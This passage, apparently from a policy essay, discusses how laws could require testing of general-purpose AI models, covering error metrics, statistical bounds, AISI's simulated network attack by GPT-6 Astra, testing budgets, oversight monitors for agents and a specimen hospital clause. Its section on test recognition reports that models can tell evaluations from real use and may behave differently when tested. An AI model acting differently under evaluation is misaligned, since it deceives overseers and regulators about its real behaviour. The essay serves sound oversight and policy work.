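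| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, against thresholds the developer sets | Developer; outsiders optional | Framework and summary of results | Only if the framework contains one | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Developer; outsiders optional | Framework and summary of results | Only if the framework contains one | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
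| US voluntary framework | Not public | Federal government | None required, as far as is known | None in the framework, but the government has used export controls | None in the framework |
| White House accord | None known | Outside auditors or evaluators | Unclear | None known | None |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreed with the company | METR and others | Evaluators' reports, with redactions | None | None |

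## Which features of these orders would work for general-purpose models?

Most of these features could work if each rule covers one use or one ability. Rite Aid's system had a single job, so a tester could count how often it matched the wrong face. A law that only requires a general-purpose model to be "accurate" or "safe" doesn't define what a tester should count.

Record-keeping is the easiest feature to carry over to general-purpose models, and numerical limits are the hardest because the worst failures may be too rare to detect with any affordable test.

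### A defined metric

A general-purpose model has no single error rate, even within one field. In 2026, several organizations measured how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could hack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on a simulated company network and described the test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reported its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses OpenAI's own figures.

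| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network | Broke in on every completed run |
| ExploitBench | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber | 38% (86 of 226 challenges) |

A law restricting any model that scores above 50% for "hacking ability" would apply to GPT-6 Astra under two of these tests but not the other three.

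Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security workers, responded to 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. A third version, without the system-level safeguards, responded to 2%, presumably because the model itself still refused. A rule that requires testing "with safeguards off" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which safeguards.

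A usable metric must specify the model version, the task and the failure. For example, a tester could measure how often a particular model, running with a hospital's instructions, leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge summary. This test wouldn't cover the model's other uses, so a regulator would have to choose uses where mistakes are serious and can be counted.

### A numerical limit, and failures too rare to find

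The calculation for checking Pieces' hallucination rate also works in reverse. It gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, after n independent trials with no failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers call this the "rule of three" and use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect.

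With 3,000 clean trials, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%. A model at that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts:

| Clean trials | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 520 | Above 0.57% |
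| 2,100 | Above 0.14% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% |

The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many variations on the same prompt, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others too. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 300 groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. By Kaur's approximation, they are equivalent to only about 1,600 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19%.

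Even a very large test can establish a maximum failure rate only for inputs like those tested. Kaur compared two popular suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Finding no failures on these prompts therefore doesn't establish a maximum failure rate for ordinary use. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

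Kaur still sees some use for such tests. A numerical limit makes sense for fairly common failures, because about 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight suites are larger than that. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts would be weak evidence, and wants developers to rely on something else.

One alternative is a skilled team that adapts its attacks as it goes. Suppose such a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. But somebody first has to measure those success rates on models known to be safe or unsafe. Developers rarely publish such figures.

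A limit also covers only the failures somebody thought to define. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure. The developer can check the estimate as often as it likes and stop testing when it is low enough. With ordinary statistics, stopping this way would make the result too optimistic. The method still requires test inputs that resemble real use, or a known way to correct for the difference.

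### Operational testing

Zero Energy shows how much a test's conditions limit what its result can show about deployment. The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI didn't plant any route into it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

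GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on that network under those conditions. This is strong evidence of its ability, but the conditions differed from real ones in several ways:

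- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.
- The network had automated protection but no security team, which might have noticed an attack that went on for 15 hours.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

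Not all of these differences helped the models. A real company's network has more to navigate but also more ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The next version of the network will separately test attackers who start outside and attackers who already have a foothold.

The public can't use the models in the form AISI tested. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if attempts were independent, which they aren't in practice, an attacker with an 8.5% chance per try would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts more closely.

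A rule therefore needs two kinds of test. Testing the model without safeguards measures what could happen if somebody stole it or got around its protections, while testing the finished product in a realistic setting measures the risk from ordinary use. A company allowed to choose between them would presumably choose the test it expected to pass.

### How hard the testers try

A tester who makes little effort can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding benchmark when the researchers did little to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% when they did more.

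McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much more room to work than most published tests allow. They measured this in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and let the models submit many answers:

| Benchmark | Usual maximum, in tokens | New maximum | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
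| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In a related set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores understate what they could do.

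A developer that wants a low score for a dangerous ability has a reason to stop testing early. A rule could set a minimum budget and let the tester raise it until a larger budget no longer improves the model's score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but this is less reassuring because AISI says that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

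Tests of product quality have the opposite problem. A developer might use careful instructions and a large budget in the test, then sell customers a cheaper setup, so these tests should use everyday settings.

### Test recognition

Volkswagen's cars detected the emissions test, and AI models can often recognize tests too. In 2025, Needham and colleagues examined whether nine leading models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models the same task with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

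Both groups scored the models by how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 in 2025, and the 12 models in 2026 scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The two studies used different sets of transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But in the 2026 study, each AI company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

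These studies measured whether models could recognize a test when asked. Without being asked, a model might never consider the question, or might consider it and behave the same. The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' internal signals of being in a test also changed their safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed remarks about being in a test from models' written reasoning and found small effects at most.

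Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to tell whether the model has recognized a test, because the reasoning may not show it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

This uncertainty can leave a regulator without a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. A rule should therefore specify that an inconclusive test doesn't count as a pass.

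Testers can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently during tests by using real past requests and reporting how easily the model can tell them from live ones. Regulators could also compare test results with records from after release. An unexplained gap would be enough reason to test again, and as with defeat devices in truck engines, regulators wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to cheat.

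### Repeat testing after changes

Rite Aid's order required accuracy tests at least once a year, which is not often enough for models that can change every few weeks, sometimes without a new name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one AISI network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial system, which no earlier model had done.

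A full test after every small change would be too expensive. One solution is to run a short, fixed set of trials after each change, and a full test for any major version or whenever the short trials show a clear shift. New instructions, tools and safeguards have to count as changes, because each can alter behavior even if the underlying model stays the same.

The tests also go out of date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models. ExploitBench had become saturated, so OpenAI also used a version with newer flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and that the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

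A law that named a benchmark could therefore be obsolete before it took effect. A better law would name the ability to be tested and let a testing body replace the tasks. The body should keep new tasks secret, as NIST does with its test photos, so that developers can't train models on them. Saturation is less of a problem in tests of product quality, where a perfect score is the goal.

### Human review

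Human review would work well for general-purpose models when they are used in slow, important decisions. A doctor can compare a draft summary with the patient's record before signing it. Testers could plant mistakes in the summaries to test doctors, just as they could plant face matches to test store employees.

Human review works much less well for AI agents that run for hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Much of that was probably text the model read repeatedly, but even 1% of it would be around half a million words, which would take a person more than 30 hours to read, twice as long as the run itself.

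For agents, a rule should require approval before certain actions, such as sending money, deleting data or connecting to an outside computer. Software could monitor the agent's other actions and alert a person to anything unusual. The rule would then also need to require testing of that software, because people can't review what it fails to flag.

### An independent tester and kept records

An independent tester is at least as useful for a general-purpose model as for face recognition, because testing depends so much on choices the developer could quietly make in its own favor. As with the assessors in privacy cases, it matters who chooses the tester and what the tester can see. The tester also needs enough time to test the model and access to it without its safeguards.

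AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its safety document for the model on November 17, and AISI published its results on December 1. Four days were enough for 12 runs, but would leave little time to investigate an unexpected result. A rule could guarantee several weeks of access to the version the developer plans to release, and require the tester to report before release.

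Test records should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. They should cover the exact model version, instructions, budget and safeguards, every trial including abandoned ones, and how the tester decided what counted as a failure. Developers already hold most of this information but seldom publish it. In nine published safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

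Even that result was ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its document for Claude 2, a 2023 model, that the model had given a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers could work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response, and the rate per response is closer to what a user experiences.

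Records of real use are more sensitive because people tell chatbots private things. A rule could let inspectors search the records on the company's own computers and require the company to delete most conversations after a fixed period.

### A duty to stop

A duty to stop works only if the trigger is clear and the law specifies what must follow. OpenAI's safety policy has a fairly clear trigger. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before it had finished testing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that level.

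"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It can work for a specific ability that testers can try hard to elicit. Developers could not meet it if the law asked them to rule out every harmful output, since no number of clean trials can bring the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs to zero.

What happens after a Critical rating is less clear. AISI said its results supported the rating, but OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made the decision under its own policy. A law with the same trigger would have to specify whether safeguards are enough and who tests them.

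Stopping the use of a general-purpose model would also be more disruptive than it was for Rite Aid, which could switch off its cameras and keep selling medicine. Hospitals, banks and schools might all depend on the same model, so an order should normally stop one use or one version and let customers go back to an older one. For a model that anybody can download, the duty has to apply before release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

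### Should a rule fix numbers or processes?

Supporters of numerical limits can argue that a judge can compare a result with a limit much more easily than decide whether a testing program was "reasonable", the kind of wording that led a court to vacate the LabMD order. Without a limit, a company can hold meetings and write reports, then release the product unchanged. Meta, by contrast, improved its housing ads while its targets were rising.

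Supporters of process rules reply that a number can be arbitrary or out of date, and that companies will work to improve the score instead of the product. McFadyen and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since the same model can gain 12 points from a larger budget. Process rules can also cover dangers nobody foresaw when writing the law.

Whether a rule should limit the failure rate or specify the testing process should depend on how common the failure is. If a few thousand trials can measure it, a limit is practical and gives a company less room to argue. For rare disasters, a limit would be mostly symbolic, so the rule should specify the process instead. Such a rule can still be precise. For example, it could require the company to give an outside team four weeks with the finished model and a stated computing budget, and a judge could easily tell whether the company had obeyed.

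### Should the developer or the deployer have to test?

The developer trains the model, controls its safeguards, and can test for dangerous abilities before anyone else has access. One good test by the developer can protect thousands of businesses, many of them too small to run their own tests. If the duty to test fell only on the businesses that deploy the model, nobody would have to test for the theft or misuse of the model itself.

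But the developer doesn't know every setting in which the model will be used. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes an experiment that would change only the product around a model. One version would answer directly, a second would first ask about unclear requests, a third would wait for the user to approve a plan, and a fourth would show its uncertainty and help users check the answer. If results differed much between versions, a test of the model alone would be a poor guide to the products.

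The Rite Aid case supports giving the deployer some duties, because no vendor test could have covered Rite Aid's choice of photos or its instructions to employees.

Developers should test for dangerous abilities and test general safeguards, while deployers should test the particular use. Each could blame the other for failures, so the developer should have to disclose its test conditions and warn customers about changes. A deployer that can't get this information shouldn't use the model for anything important.

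### A specimen clause

The following clause applies only when a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries for doctors to check. It covers one mistake, leaving out or misstating a drug allergy, which could lead another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

> The Hospital may use the System to draft discharge summaries only if the System has passed this test within the past 12 months and has not changed since. A Tester assigned by the Regulator must select 10,000 different patients at random from the past year's discharges that list a drug allergy, and run the System on their records with its everyday settings. The System passes if no more than four drafts omit or misstate a listed drug allergy. An incomplete test is not a pass. The Tester must keep every draft for three years and send all results to the Regulator. If the System fails, the Hospital must stop using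 it within 24 hours, and may request a new test, on new records, only after correcting the cause. The Hospital may use only a model whose Developer gives 30 days' notice of changes.

Each phrase closes a gap:

| Phrase | Why the clause needs it |
|---|---|
| "draft discharge summaries" | Limits the test to one use with a known purpose |
| "has not changed since" | Makes a new model, instruction or safeguard trigger a new test |
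| "whom the Regulator assigns" | Stops the hospital from choosing a lenient tester |
| "everyday settings" | Prevents a special setup or larger budget for the test |
| "10,000 different patients" | Keeps the trials roughly independent |
| "at random from the past year's discharges" | Makes the inputs resemble real use and harder to recognize as a test |
| "that list a drug allergy" | Keeps easy cases from diluting the error rate |
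| "no more than four drafts" | Defines failure without arguments about statistics |
| "omit or misstate" | Gives the tester a record to compare each draft with |
| "An incomplete test is not a pass" | Removes the incentive to abandon a test that is going badly |
| "keep every draft" | Lets a second tester repeat the count |
| "within 24 hours" | Leaves no room to debate whether the risk is acceptable |
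| "only after correcting the cause" | Stops the hospital from repeating the test until it gets lucky |
| "30 days' notice" | Gives the hospital time to test before the model changes |

The clause aims to exclude systems that make this mistake in one summary in 1,000 or more. A test with 3,000 records and no mistakes allowed would do that too, but it would also reject many good systems:

| True error rate | Chance of passing with 3,000 records, no mistakes allowed | Chance of passing with 10,000 records, four allowed |
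|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | Over 99% |

Software can reduce the cost of checking 10,000 drafts by comparing most of them with the allergy list. A pharmacist could check every draft the software flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many mistakes the software misses. Small hospitals might have to pool their records, which would work only if they use the same system and settings.

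The right limit on omitted allergies is a medical judgment. Before setting it, the regulator should measure how often doctors' summaries leave out an allergy. If doctors do so once in 200 summaries, a limit of one in 1,000 could keep out a system that makes this mistake less often than they do. The regulator would also need separate clauses for other serious mistakes, such as wrong doses, because a system could pass this test and still make them often.
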